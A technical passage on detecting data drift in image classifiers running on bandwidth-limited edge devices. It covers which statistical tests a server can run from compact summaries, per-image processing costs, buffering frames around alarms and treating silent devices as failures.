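This comes to 130 bytes. A server can use the confidence ranges for an approximate KS test, the class counts for a chi-squared test, and the daily totals for CUSUM. The confidence ranges should extend below the device's reporting threshold, because a drop in confidence shows up there first. MMD needs the features of every image, which would take hundreds of bytes each, so the device would have to run that test itself.

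Almansour and Tonguz found that single-image checks took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, excluding the time to run the model. An edge board would be slower. Simple counts add almost no processing time, so a board already close to its limit should start with those. Ryu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in retraining systems, where updating at fixed intervals wastes computation when little has changed, while waiting for a drift alarm adds monitoring overhead.

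Besides the timed images on its memory card, the device can keep the latest few hundred frames and store them permanently when an alarm goes off. If the link allows one or two image uploads a day, a random frame is best for measuring accuracy, while a frame from just after an alarm is more useful for finding the cause. Missing messages are also a warning, so the server should treat several days without a message as a failure rather than an absence of animals.
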